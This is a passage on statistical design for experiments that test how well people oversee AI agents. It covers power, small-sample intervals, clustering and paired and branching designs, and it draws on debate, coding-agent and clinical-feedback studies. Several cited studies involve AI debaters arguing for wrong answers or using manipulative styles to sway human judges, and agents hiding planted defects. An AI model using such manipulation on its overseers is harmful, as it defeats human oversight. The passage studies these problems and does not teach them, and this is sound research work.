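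Low pay can distort the results even when no judges drop out. If it attracts equally inexperienced judges to both conditions, the comparison is fair, but the measured benefit may not apply to senior experts. A critique might help a novice who doesn't know what to look for but add little for a specialist. Alternatively, only the specialist might be able to tell when the critique is wrong.

A separate risk is that cheaper reference graders may be less accurate. As the first section showed, a true gain of 10 points appears as 8 if the reference verdict is right 90% of the time. Paying graders less would fund 2.5 times as many episodes, which lowers the standard error by about 37%. A real effect would therefore still be easier to detect, unless the accuracy of the reference verdicts fell from 90% to below about 75%. But the measured gain would be too small: at 80% accuracy, the 10 points would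 appear as 6. This calculation assumes that the reference graders' errors are independent of the judges' errors and that the judges themselves are no worse, so it only justifies testing cheaper graders in a pilot.

METR considered remedies including shorter and more intense experiments, possibly with higher pay, and studies in which everyone works on a fixed task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) piloted the fixed-task design, giving each participant eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. Participants were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Nobody had to work without AI, which removed the developers' main reason for refusing. An oversight study could similarly compare two kinds of critique,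 but it would need a separate unaided group to find out whether either critique is better than none.

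## How large an effect a small study can detect

The $60,000 in the running example buys 58 episodes, or 29 under each condition. For a study of that size to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement, an AI critique would have to raise the judges' accuracy by about 37 percentage points. This figure is the study's minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference it would detect with 80% power.

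### Where the 37 points come from

Researchers usually count a difference as detected, or statistically significant, when its 95% confidence interval excludes zero, meaning the difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. This rule is a two-sided test at the 5% level: if the critique has no effect, 5% of studies will still give a false alarm.

A true difference of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass this threshold only half the time, because the observed difference is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. In 20% of studies, it falls more than 0.84 standard errors below. For the other 80% to pass the threshold, the true difference must be

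1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the same rule for comparing AI models on benchmarks. For two independent groups of *n* verdicts each, with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard error of the difference is √((*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))/*n*). Near 50% accuracy, each product is about 0.25, the largest value it can take. The minimum detectable effect is then

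2.8 × √(0.5/*n*) ≈ 1.98/√*n*.

| Episodes per condition | Cost at $1,024 per episode | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $20,480 | 63 points |
| 29 | $59,392 | 37 points |
| 100 | $204,800 | 20 points |
| 400 | $819,200 | 10 points |

Errors in the reference verdicts raise these figures further. If those verdicts are right 90% of the time, the critique would need to add about 46 points to produce a measured gain of 37.

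The larger entries in the table are rough, because a big effect moves at least one group's accuracy away from 50%, and verdicts vary less there. If judges are right 75% of the time without help, a critique would have to raise their accuracy to about 98% for a study with 29 episodes per condition to detect the gain reliably. A harmful critique would have to lower their accuracy by 34 points, to about 41%. An increase from 75% to 85% would be valuable in practice, but the study would have only a 16% chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 80% would take 247 episodes per condition and cost about $506,000.

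Miller suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000 questions, which in one worked example is enough to detect a difference of 3 points. That target is sensible when a program does the grading, but 1,000 episodes like the hospital ones would cost about $1 million.

### Better intervals for small samples

The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve that averages of many independent verdicts approximately follow. But an average of ten yes-or-no verdicts can take only 11 values, and when accuracy is near 100%, most of the variation is on one side. The standard error is also estimated from the same few verdicts, so if all ten are right, it is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. In their simulations, normal-approximation intervals meant to contain the true accuracy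 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer.

The normal approximation can make a difference look significant when an exact test does not. Suppose all ten judges with a critique reach the right verdict, while seven of ten judges without one do. The approximation gives an interval of about 2 to 58 percentage points for the difference, which excludes zero. But if the critique had no effect, the three errors would all fall in the same group 21% of the time. That probability is the p-value from Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible arrangements of the errors instead of assuming a bell curve, and it is well above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

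For a single accuracy, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval. It contains every true accuracy that would make the observed result unsurprising, and it calculates the spread separately for each of them. With an observed accuracy *p* from *n* verdicts and *z* = 1.96, its limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

The Wilson interval is 72% to 100% for ten right verdicts out of ten, and 40% to 89% for seven out of ten. Newcombe's 1998 method combines these into an interval for the difference, which is −4 to 60 percentage points and includes zero.

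Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian interval for the difference in accuracy between two small groups, partly because it takes only a few lines of code. The calculation first treats every accuracy as equally likely, then updates this with the verdicts. It then draws thousands of plausible pairs of accuracies, and the interval is the middle 95% of the differences between them.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends Wilson intervals for right-or-wrong data, after simulating many methods on samples below 100. Arawjo strongly advises against the bootstrap, a popular method of resampling the observed data, because its intervals were too narrow in almost every case. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. That cutoff is partly a matter of judgement, but a study with ten episodes per condition would fall below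 it. Arawjo has not yet validated the software's intervals for comparing separate groups, so the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues are the better guide for the design in the running example.

Better intervals represent the uncertainty more accurately, but they don't add information. Suppose unaided judges are right half the time and aided judges are always right. With ten episodes per condition, Fisher's exact test would detect even this difference in only 62% of studies.

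### When nobody misses a fault

A perfect record tempts researchers to conclude that failures are very rare. If judges miss a share *f* of faults, the chance that they catch all of *n* independent faults is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that a perfect record leaves plausible:

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

If judges catch all 29 faults, the one-sided 95% upper bound on their miss rate is 9.8%. Judges who miss one fault in ten would still catch all 29 in about 5% of studies. The exact two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% error on each side, extends to 12%.

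Only faulty episodes count towards this bound. If half of the 29 episodes in a condition are faulty, judges have only about 14 chances to miss a fault, and even if they miss none, the true miss rate could be as high as 19%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 faulty episodes with no misses. A few misses are enough for a small study to show that an arrangement is unsafe, but a small study can't show that one is safe when rare failures matter.

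### Verdicts from the same judge

The calculations so far assume independent verdicts. In practice, a careful judge tends to be right on many episodes and a careless one wrong on many, so ten verdicts from one person contain less information than one verdict from each of ten people. The intracluster correlation, ρ (rho), measures this resemblance. It is the share of the total variance that lies between judges, by the definition in *Statistical Considerations for the Design and Analysis of Pragmatic Trials*. In a comparison where each judge works under only one condition, *m* verdicts from one judge are worth

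*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent verdicts.

Suppose five judges supply the 29 verdicts in each condition, about six each. With ρ = 0.1, the 29 verdicts carry as much information as about 19 independent ones, and the minimum detectable effect rises from 37 to 45 points. With ρ = 0.2, they carry as much as about 15, and the minimum detectable effect rises to 52 points. The spread between judges is also hard to estimate from so few, which raises the multiplier from 2.8 to about 3.2. With ρ = 0.1, this increases the minimum detectable effect from 45 to 51 points.

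However many episodes one judge grades, the verdicts give no more information than 1/ρ independent verdicts, which is five if ρ is 0.2. Hiring more judges can therefore be better than having the same judges grade more episodes, even after paying for the extra training. The budget buys 55 episodes with ten trained judges, or 45 with a newly trained judge for each episode. If ρ is 0.1, the first design could detect a difference as small as 46 points and the second a difference as small as 42. The second design detects smaller differences than the first once ρ exceeds about 0.05.

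Nobody seems to have established a typical ρ for experts who judge agent work. In education research, where students are grouped in classes, most values lie between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*. Shared material can produce much higher values. Miller found that on DROP, a benchmark that asks many questions about each passage, the standard error was three times as large after accounting for the shared passages. If every passage had the same number of questions, this would imply a ρ of about 0.5. On another reading benchmark, the standard error grew by only 10%. An oversight study that reuses a task for several episodes has the same problem, so researchers should estimate ρ for tasks as well as for judges.

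### Human debate against consultancy

Published experiments with far more than 29 verdicts per condition have produced uncertain results. In 2023, Michael and colleagues compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. When the experts were human, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference with a p-value of 0.04.

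The counts that fit these figures are 130 and 71 correct verdicts, which give a difference of about 10 points, with a confidence interval from almost zero to 21. The standard error is a little over 5 points, so the smallest gain the study had an 80% chance of detecting was about 15 points. If debate adds 10 points, fewer than half of studies this size would detect it.

Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their verdicts were not independent. Nineteen people served as debaters and judges, some questions appeared in several debates, and the mix of participants differed between conditions. Judges also varied in skill, and the two best together judged 36 human debates and got all of them right. If the 19 people had shared the judging equally and ρ were only 0.05, the interval would widen to about −1 to 22 points. That may be too wide, because people who judged under both conditions brought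 the same skill to each. Michael and colleagues also ran robustness checks. The result is still promising evidence that debate helps, but the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

### Thirty-six people overseeing a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with an AI coding agent. In each of two rounds, one of three tasks contained a planted defect that the supplied checks did not reveal. Participants found and fixed the defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. Both rounds used the same kinds of task and the same display. By the second round, participants had practised and had seen how their first three solutions had done, so the increase reflects learning or greater suspicion rather than a better oversight condition.

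The increase is 24 points. Treating the 71 results as coming from 71 different people gives an interval of about 2 to 46 points. But the same people took part in both rounds, so each person's general skill affects both results and cancels out when the rounds are compared. The comparison therefore depends on the people whose results changed. Sixteen participants fixed one defect and missed the other, and the totals imply 12 of them improved and 4 got worse.

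An interval based on these changes is about 2 to 44 points, only slightly narrower. Repeated measurements narrow the interval most when each person's results are similar across rounds, and here the correlation between rounds was only about 0.1. If improving and getting worse were equally likely, 8% of studies would show a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4, so the change is not statistically significant in an exact test.

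Dissanayake and colleagues report a much smaller p-value, 0.009, from a statistical model that also accounts for which task each person had. The tasks were very unequal, with participants fixing the defect 8% of the time in one and 75% of the time in another. Accounting for this difference removes noise that the simple count of changes leaves in, but the strength of the evidence then depends on the model. Because reasonable choices of analysis can lead to different conclusions, a study this small should name its main analysis before collecting data.

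### Manipulated debates with 297 judges

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger experiment. People read an AI-written debate about a detective story and decided which side was accusing the real culprit. In 297 cases, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon or extra length. Each person judged only one debate.

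When side A used the manipulative style, 66.9% of judges chose side A, compared with 49.7% when side B used it. Liu and colleagues define the effect as half of this gap, a shift of 8.6 points towards the manipulative side, with an interval of 2.9 to 14.2. With about 148 judges in each group, the study had 80% power to detect a gap of about 16 points, or a shift of about 8, so nearly 300 judges were just enough for an effect of this size.

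The researchers could afford to have 400 people complete the study because each session took about 15 minutes and had a base payment of $4.50. Base pay came to $1,800, including pay for people whose answers were later excluded and people who saw an unmanipulated debate. The same amount would buy fewer than six expert judgements in the running example.

The 297 people shared 64 debates based on four stories, and the main analysis treats their choices as independent. If choices about the same debate were correlated at ρ = 0.1, the interval would widen to about 2 to 15 points and still exclude zero. Four stories are too few to show how much the effect varies from story to story, however many people read them. The researchers kept only manipulations that swayed at least one of six AI judges and none in the opposite direction, so the shift may be larger than an unselected manipulation would cause.

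### Why weak studies exaggerate

Suppose accuracy is near 50% and a critique truly raises it by 10 percentage points. With 29 episodes per condition, the standard error of the difference is 13 points, so an observed difference must exceed 26 points to be significant. Any significant result in the right direction would therefore be at least 2.6 times the true effect because of chance, even if the researchers did nothing wrong.

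The table shows what would happen over many repetitions of the same study, using the normal approximation.

| Episodes per condition | Power to detect a true gain of 10 points | Average size of a significant result | Significant results in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 53 points | 11% |
| 29 | 12% | 32 points | 3% |
| 100 | 29% | 18 points | 0.1% |
| 400 | 81% | 11 points | Almost none |

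A striking result from a tiny sample therefore calls for caution. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The 41-point gap would suggest that a visible failure makes people vigilant only briefly, but the 11 cases came from just six people. Even if all the cases were independent, the gap would have to exceed about 26 points to be significant, so a true difference of 10 or 15 points could reach significance only if the sample greatly exaggerated it. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive and say the comparison may have been underpowered.

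The distortion spreads through the literature if researchers publish mainly significant results. Many of the large gains they report would then shrink in larger repeat studies. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) cites a 2020 finding by Card and colleagues that many standard test sets for language models are too small to reliably detect the differences that papers report.

### What a null result leaves open

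A study with 12% power to detect a 10-point gain will miss a real gain of that size 88% of the time. It will probably find no significant difference whether or not the critique works, so that result is weak evidence either way.

Liu and colleagues also estimated the effect of each of their four manipulations separately. The estimated shifts ranged from 7 to 11 points, with standard errors of 5.5 to 5.8, and none was statistically significant. If each manipulation caused a true shift of 8.6 points, each test would fail to reach significance about two thirds of the time, and all four would fail in about one study in five. These results are therefore no reason to think that any of the four manipulations is harmless, and Liu and colleagues do not conclude that any is.

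Dissanayake and colleagues describe a result of the coding experiment less carefully. Participants fixed 14 of 36 silent defects before they had seen a visible failure in the round and 14 of 35 afterwards. The paper says this warning "did not improve" detection, but a simple interval for the change runs from about −22 to +24 percentage points, so the warning could have substantially improved or worsened detection.

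A related mistake is to compare a significant result with a non-significant one and conclude that the two effects differ. Michael and colleagues found no significant difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies, and the interval for the difference is about −15 to +10 points. The benefit of debate was about 13 points larger with people than with GPT-4, but the interval for that difference runs from −4 to 29 points. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether the type of debater matters, even though the benefit was significant only with people.

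To support a claim that a critique makes little difference, researchers should first decide which effects would be too small to matter, then collect enough data for the whole confidence interval to fall within that range. If the limit is 10 points in either direction and the critique truly has no effect, an 80% chance of meeting this standard requires about 525 episodes per condition when accuracy is near 50%. At $1,024 per episode, the two conditions would cost almost $1.1 million in total, more than it costs to detect a real effect of 10 points.

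### When a small study is still worth running

A small study can detect some large effects. For example, the chat assistant in Bowman and colleagues' experiment raised accuracy on timed reading questions by 28 points. About 43 independent verdicts per condition would give 80% power to detect a gain of that size, and 29 would give about 64%. A group that expects its aid to have a very large effect, for example by letting judges check something they otherwise couldn't, may reasonably spend $60,000 on a direct comparison.

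A small sample can also be enough for questions that don't require a comparison. In the coding experiment, participants who missed a silent defect rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. The Wilson interval is 65% to 89%, or somewhat wider after allowing for people who missed two defects. Even at the lower end, participants were highly confident in most of the cases where they handed over faulty code, which is useful to know before designing an aid that relies on people noticing their own doubts.

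A pilot shows how long judging takes, whether experts agree on the reference verdict and whether the instructions make sense. Dissanayake and colleagues changed their interface and tasks after a pilot with six people. That pilot did not show how unequal the tasks were, so researchers should pilot more episodes if they need to balance difficulty. They should not use the effect observed in a pilot to choose the size of the main study. With ten episodes per condition, the observed effect has a standard error of 22 points, and a pilot that overestimates the true effect by chance would lead to a main study that is far too small.

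Combining several small studies can reveal an effect that each is too small to detect alone. The four estimates for Liu and colleagues' manipulations were inconclusive separately, but the combined estimate had about half the standard error and was significant. Fourteen studies with 29 episodes per condition would together reach the 400 per condition needed to detect a gain of 10 points, if they used similar tasks, aids and scoring rules. The research groups would need to share individual verdicts, labeled by judge and task, so that a later analysis could account for clustering by either. They would also need to publish every result. If they published only the significant ones, a true gain of 10 points would appear to be about 30, however many studies were combined.

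## Judging the same episode under each condition

In the $60,000 study, each episode gets one judgement, either with the AI critique or without it. The researchers could instead collect a judgement on every episode under both conditions. This paired design lowers the minimum detectable effect from 37 points to about 23.

### Why pairing makes the comparison more precise

Some episodes are harder to judge than others. In an unpaired study, one condition may get more of the easy episodes by chance, and the researchers could mistake the resulting difference for an effect of the critique. In a paired study, both conditions cover the same episodes, so their difficulty cancels out when the researchers compare the conditions.

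Let *A* and *B* be the scores, 0 or 1, for the two verdicts on one episode. The variance of their difference is

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*).

The covariance, Cov(*A*, *B*), is positive if the two verdicts tend to be right on the same episodes. Over *L* episodes, pairing then lowers the variance of the mean difference by (2/*L*) × Cov(*A*, *B*) compared with an unpaired design, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) shows for human grades. If both conditions have accuracy *p* and the verdicts have correlation *r*, the variance of the difference for one episode is 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), so a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance compared with no correlation.

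Miller calls this reduction "free" when researchers compare AI models on a benchmark, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons in general. The models answer the same questions anyway, and they can start each run with no memory of the last. Lamberti (2026), in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, gave seven AI models the same 36 programming tasks with two formats of reviewer feedback and ran every combination 13 times. Human judgements are harder to repeat in an oversight experiment, because each extra verdict costs $324 in the running example and people remember what they have read.

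### Discordant episodes and McNemar's test

An episode is discordant if the verdict is right under one condition and wrong under the other. Only discordant episodes affect the measured difference. Suppose 44 episodes give these results:

| | Right without critique | Wrong without critique | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with critique | 24 | 11 | 35 |
| Wrong with critique | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Total | 27 | 17 | 44 |

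Accuracy is 80% with the critique and 61% without it. The 18-point difference comes entirely from the 14 discordant episodes, of which 11 were judged correctly only with the critique and 3 only without it.

If the critique had no effect, each discordant episode would be equally likely to favour either condition. McNemar's test checks whether the split is too uneven for that. With *b* discordant episodes in favour of the critique and *c* against it, the test statistic is

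*z* = (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*),

and the usual threshold of 1.96 applies. Here *z* is 8/√14, or 2.14, which gives a p-value of 0.033.

That p-value relies on the normal approximation. The exact test treats the discordant episodes as coin tosses and gives 0.057, which is not significant. The mid-p version is a compromise that gives half weight to splits exactly as uneven as the observed one, and its p-value is 0.035.

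Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared these versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The normal version exceeded the intended 5% limit on false alarms in 29% of scenarios, though never by more than half a percentage point. The mid-p version never exceeded it. The exact version kept its false-alarm rate below 4% but had less power. To detect a 25-percentage-point difference with 80% power, it needed 49 pairs on average, compared with 43 for the mid-p version. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p test and advise against the exact one.

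The choice of test matters for the coding experiment in the previous section. Its split of 12 to 4 was not significant in the exact test, but the mid-p value is 0.049.

The minimum detectable effect follows from the same counts. Each episode contributes a difference of 1, 0 or −1. If *d* is the share of discordant episodes, the variance of these differences is *d* minus the square of the average difference, which is close to *d* unless the effect is large. With *n* episodes, the minimum detectable effect is therefore about

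2.8 × √(*d*/*n*).

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026) reports a comparison of two ways to choose video frames for an AI model. On 200 questions, the model was right with only the new method 22 times and with only the old method 15 times, a gain of 3.5 points. The minimum detectable effect was 8.5 points. On the full set of 900 questions, the gain was 1.2 points, and in 36% of random 200-question subsets the old method did better. Pairing makes a small study more precise, but not enough to reliably detect effects this small.

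A low discordant share also limits how large the difference can be. If only four of 44 episodes are discordant, the difference can't exceed 9 percentage points, and it isn't significant even if all four favour the critique (mid-p = 0.06).

### What $60,000 buys in a paired study

With two judgements per episode, each episode costs $1,348 and the budget covers 44, as in the earlier cost example. If the two judgements differ on 30% of the episodes, the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × √(0.3/44), or about 23 percentage points. An unpaired study would need about 147 episodes and $150,000 to detect an effect of the same size.

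The minimum detectable effect falls from 37 to 23 points for two reasons. First, both verdicts share one agent run and one reference verdict, so the same money pays for 44 verdicts per condition instead of 29. If the verdicts were uncorrelated and accuracy was near 50%, half of the episodes would be discordant, and this saving alone would lower the minimum detectable effect to 30 points. Second, the verdicts are correlated, which lowers it from 30 to 23.

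The balance changes when the reference verdict is free, for example because the outcome can be read from a database.

| Case | Unpaired | Paired, uncorrelated verdicts | Paired, 30% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference verdict costs $600 | 37 points | 30 points | 23 points |
| Reference verdict costs nothing | 24 points | 22 points | 17 points |

With little fixed cost to share, most of the gain has to come from correlation.

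These figures assume accuracy near 50%. If accuracy is 75%, the first row's three figures become about 32, 26 and 23 points, because even uncorrelated verdicts would be discordant on only 37.5% of episodes. A 30% discordant share then implies a correlation of just 0.2. That share could easily arise. Suppose half of the episodes are easy, with 95% of verdicts right, and half are hard, with 55% right. Two equally skilled judges working separately would then give discordant verdicts on about 30% of episodes, even if the critique made no difference.

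Planners should not assume a much lower share of discordant episodes without evidence. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes a paired experiment that has not been run. An early version gave a minimum detectable effect of 8 to 12 points for its smaller test sets of 36 to 48 cases. Pakhomov and Nijkamp later dropped an assumption about correlation, which raised the figure to 20 points or more. A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of the share. If three of ten pilot episodes are discordant, the Wilson interval for the true share is 11% to 60%, so the minimum detectable effect with 44 episodes could be from 14 to 33 points.

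### Paying for reference verdicts only when judges disagree

When the verdict is either accept or reject, pairing also reduces the number of reference verdicts needed. If both judges give the same verdict on an episode, they are both right or both wrong, so the episode adds nothing to the difference in their accuracy. Researchers can therefore collect both judges' verdicts first and pay for a reference verdict only when they differ.

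If the judges differ on 30% of episodes, the average cost per episode falls from $1,348 to

$100 + $648 + 0.3 × $600 = $928.

The budget then buys about 64 episodes, and the minimum detectable effect falls to 19 points.

The researchers would learn which condition is more accurate, and by how much, but not how accurate either one is. An improvement from 50% to 70% would look the same as one from 75% to 95%. Reference verdicts on a small random sample of the undisputed episodes would give a rough estimate of each condition's accuracy. The researchers also couldn't select equal numbers of sound and faulty episodes in advance unless they had planted the faults.

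Errors in the reference verdict still shrink the measured difference, and they may be more common for disputed episodes because these are probably harder than average for the reference experts too. The reference experts should not know which condition produced which verdict.

### Why one judge can't read an episode twice

Asking the same person to judge an episode under both conditions is the simplest way to get two verdicts, but it lets the first condition influence the second, which statisticians call a carry-over effect. A judge who spent two hours on the hospital analysis and found the 600 missing patients will know about them at the second reading. The effect is especially strong for long episodes, because a judge may forget most of a trajectory and still remember the one fact that decides the verdict.

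**Different judges.** One judge can review the episode with the critique and another without it. Neither has seen the episode before, and the cost is still $1,348. On any single episode, the effect of the critique can't be separated from the difference between the two judges. Random assignment keeps that difference from favouring one condition on average, but the difference still adds noise. If every judge reviews some episodes with the critique and others without it, differences in skill largely cancel out.

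Some carry-over remains, because judges may learn from the critiques what agents tend to get wrong and use that knowledge on later episodes they judge without a critique. This would make the critiques seem less useful than they are. Judging all the unaided episodes first would prevent this, but any improvement from practice would then look like an effect of the critiques.

Researchers can also keep each judge in one condition. They pair similar judges, for example by their scores on a short test, and randomly choose one from each pair to get the critique. Imai, King and Nall (2009), in *The Essential Role of Pair Matching in Cluster-Randomized Experiments*, recommend such matching whenever it is feasible. Their example is a study in Mexico that paired similar health districts, then randomly chose one from each pair for early access to an insurance programme. They found gains from matching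 with as few as three pairs, although the size of the gain depends on how similar the outcomes within a pair are.

**Counterbalanced order.** Half of the judges can read each episode unaided first, and the other half can read it with the critique first. This cancels the effects of practice and fatigue if they are equal in both orders, but judges who see the critique first can still use what they learned from it when they later judge unaided. Suppose judges are right 60% of the time alone and 80% with the critique. If those who start with the critique remember what it pointed out, they will also be right 80% of the time when they later judge unaided. Unaided accuracy will then average 70%, and the measured gain will be 10 points instead of 20.

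The researchers could discard the second readings, but each condition would then have only 22 first readings. The minimum detectable effect would be 42 points, which is larger than in the unpaired study they started with.

Waiting several weeks between readings gives judges time to forget the episode, though no practical gap will be long enough if they remember a striking fault. During the gap, judges may also gain experience, change their opinion of AI tools or leave the study, so researchers should also counterbalance the order of the conditions. At the second reading, researchers can ask whether the judge recognises the episode and check whether the reading was much quicker than the first.

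The judge can review the work alone, record a verdict, then see the critique and give a final verdict. If the critique takes the judge half an hour, each episode costs $1,099 and the budget covers 54 episodes. Judges probably keep most of their first verdicts, so the share of discordant pairs may be low. If that share is 20%, the minimum detectable effect is 17 percentage points.

The apparent gain combines the effect of the critique with the effects of extra time and an invitation to reconsider. Judges may also defend a verdict they have already written down, which would hide some of the critique's benefit. The comparison also covers only critiques that judges see after a full review. A critique shown at the start could save them hours of searching, or lead them to overlook anything it doesn't mention.

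To separate the effect of the critique from that of extra time, researchers can give half of the judges the critique after their first verdict and the other half 30 more minutes without it. But the main comparison is then between two groups of 27 episodes. If judges change 20% of verdicts with the critique and 10% without it, the minimum detectable effect rises to about 30 points.

| Method | What gets mixed up with the effect of the aid | Minimum detectable effect in the example |
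|---|---|---|
| Different judges | Differences between people, and lessons from earlier episodes | 23 points |
| Same judge, counterbalanced order | Memory of the aid | 42 points from first readings alone |
| Same judge after a long gap | Remaining memory, changes over time and dropouts | 23 points if judges forget everything and nobody leaves |
| Before and after | Extra time, reconsideration and attachment to the first verdict | 17 points, or 30 with a control group |

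For long episodes, it is usually best to use different judges for each condition. The before-and-after design is better suited to organisations that plan to use AI critiques as a second opinion, because it copies that arrangement.

### Branching from a saved point

Reviewers can also oversee an agent while it is working, not only after it finishes, and their feedback then changes what it does next. To study this, researchers can save an episode at one point and continue it once under each condition. The continuations share everything up to the saved point, so the design is paired.

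Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, used branching to test feedback to clinical AI systems. They replayed patients' records in stages, and at each stage the AI recommended tests, treatments or discharge using only the information available by then. When an AI judge found a first serious error, the researchers froze the case and continued it in four ways:

- The system received no feedback.
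- It was told only that its decision was not accepted and that it should reconsider.
- It received a structured correction with the problem, the right action and the reason.
- It received the same correction as ordinary prose.

Each branch covered the next two stages. People with clinical backgrounds then rated 150 of these events, with three raters per event, and senior physicians settled serious disagreements. The results below are weighted to account for how the researchers sampled the events.

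Without feedback, the original error was gone at the next stage in 24.0% of events. A bare rejection raised this only to 24.8%, while the structured correction raised it to 73.6%. Feedback in prose did about as well, at 72.6%. But a new, potentially unsafe problem followed the structured correction in 30.2% of events, compared with 19.7% after a bare rejection. The 95% interval for this increase is 2 to 19 percentage points.

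The raters had to see all four branches of an event, so memory was again a concern. Chen and colleagues labelled the branches A to D in a random order for each rater and showed them one at a time. Raters could see the correction only after they had finalized their ratings of all the branches. Random order prevents any one kind of feedback from always coming first, although a rater may still judge branch B more harshly after a good branch A.

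Branching used the same 150 events for all four conditions, while separate samples of that size would have needed 600. The correlation between branches seems to have improved precision only a little. The interval for the difference between the structured correction and the bare rejection, 39 to 59 points, is about as wide as two independent simple random samples of 150 would give. Uneven sampling weights may have widened the interval and hidden some of the correlation's benefit.

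The choice of branching point also affects how useful the experts' time is. The raters and physicians confirmed the original error in only 84 of the 150 events. In those 84, the advantage of the structured correction over a bare rejection was 54 points instead of 49. Because every branch starts from a suspected error, the experiment can't measure how often reviewers would interrupt sound work.

### When branches stop being comparable

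A saved episode may not restart exactly where it stopped. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, then continued them with a fixed program instead of an AI model. Five copies of each state always behaved identically to one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved data did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers, so all five copies resumed from the same wrong position. Saving the position removed the differences.

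Researchers should therefore continue one copy unchanged and compare it with the original run, as well as comparing copies with one another. Checking only the final grades would have missed the problem in this test, because they were the same in every case. If all the branches start from one restored copy, comparing them is still fair even when that copy differs from the original.

Two branches with identical feedback can end differently because the AI model adds its own randomness. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to a model hosted by another company, none of four comparable responses matched. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a paired test on two single runs may show that those runs differ without showing that the methods would differ over repeated runs. Running several continuations per condition would separate the effect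 of the condition from the model's randomness, but experts would have to grade every continuation.

Branches can also become unrealistic if researchers edit the agent's history but not its environment. Suppose the agent in the hospital example has already deleted the 600 patients from its working file. If the researchers remove the deletion from the history but leave the file unchanged, they create a situation that could never occur. They would have to restore the file as well, or branch before the deletion.

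Even perfectly restored branches diverge as the agent makes different choices. Chen and colleagues limited this by replaying the hospital's record, so every branch received the same new information. But this means a test the hospital never performed can't return a result, even if the AI is right to order it. Following branches for longer also matters. After a structured correction, 56% of events had a sound decision at the next stage, but only 40% also stayed free of new unsafe problems over both stages.

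In a live environment, one branch may repair the hospital data while another starts a new analysis. Their tenth steps then have little in common, so researchers should compare final outcomes instead of matching steps. Each branch also needs its own reference verdict. If the second continuation costs $50, an episode with two branches costs

$150 + 2 × $600 + 2 × $324 = $1,998,

and the budget buys only 30 episodes, barely more than the 29 per condition in the unpaired study. With 30% of episodes discordant, the minimum detectable effect is 28 points. Nearly all of the improvement over 37 points now depends on correlation between the branches, which weakens as they diverge.

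## What radiology's reader studies offer as a template

Radiology has a similar measurement problem. A new scanner or AI aid is useful only if it improves radiologists' diagnoses, but radiologists differ in skill and their time is expensive. The usual test is a multi-reader multi-case study, in which several radiologists (the readers) interpret images from many patients (the cases) under each imaging method. In an oversight experiment, the readers are the judges, the cases are the episodes and the imaging methods are the oversight conditions.

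The analysis of a reader study usually treats both the readers and the cases as samples from larger populations, so its conclusions apply to similar readers and patients outside the study (Hillis and Schartz, 2018, *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*). The calculation in the previous section, which gave a minimum detectable effect of 23 points for the paired study, accounted for the sampling of episodes but not of judges. It treated every episode as an independent observation, although a handful of judges would supply all the verdicts.

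### Why regulators recommend the design

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medical device. Many AI imaging devices are meant to assist clinicians, so companies often have clinicians use them in tests, according to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*. A device's accuracy alone doesn't show whether clinicians will use its output well.

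Health authorities often expect a fully crossed study, in which every reader interprets every case under every method, because readers vary so much (RAPS, *From X-Rays to AI*). According to Marra's *G4 & the balanced metric family* (2024), the FDA prefers this design for its balanced data and greater statistical power. The agency also accepts studies with different readers for each method. Its recommendations for devices that help detect disease are not binding (FDA, *Clinical Performance Assessment*, 2022).

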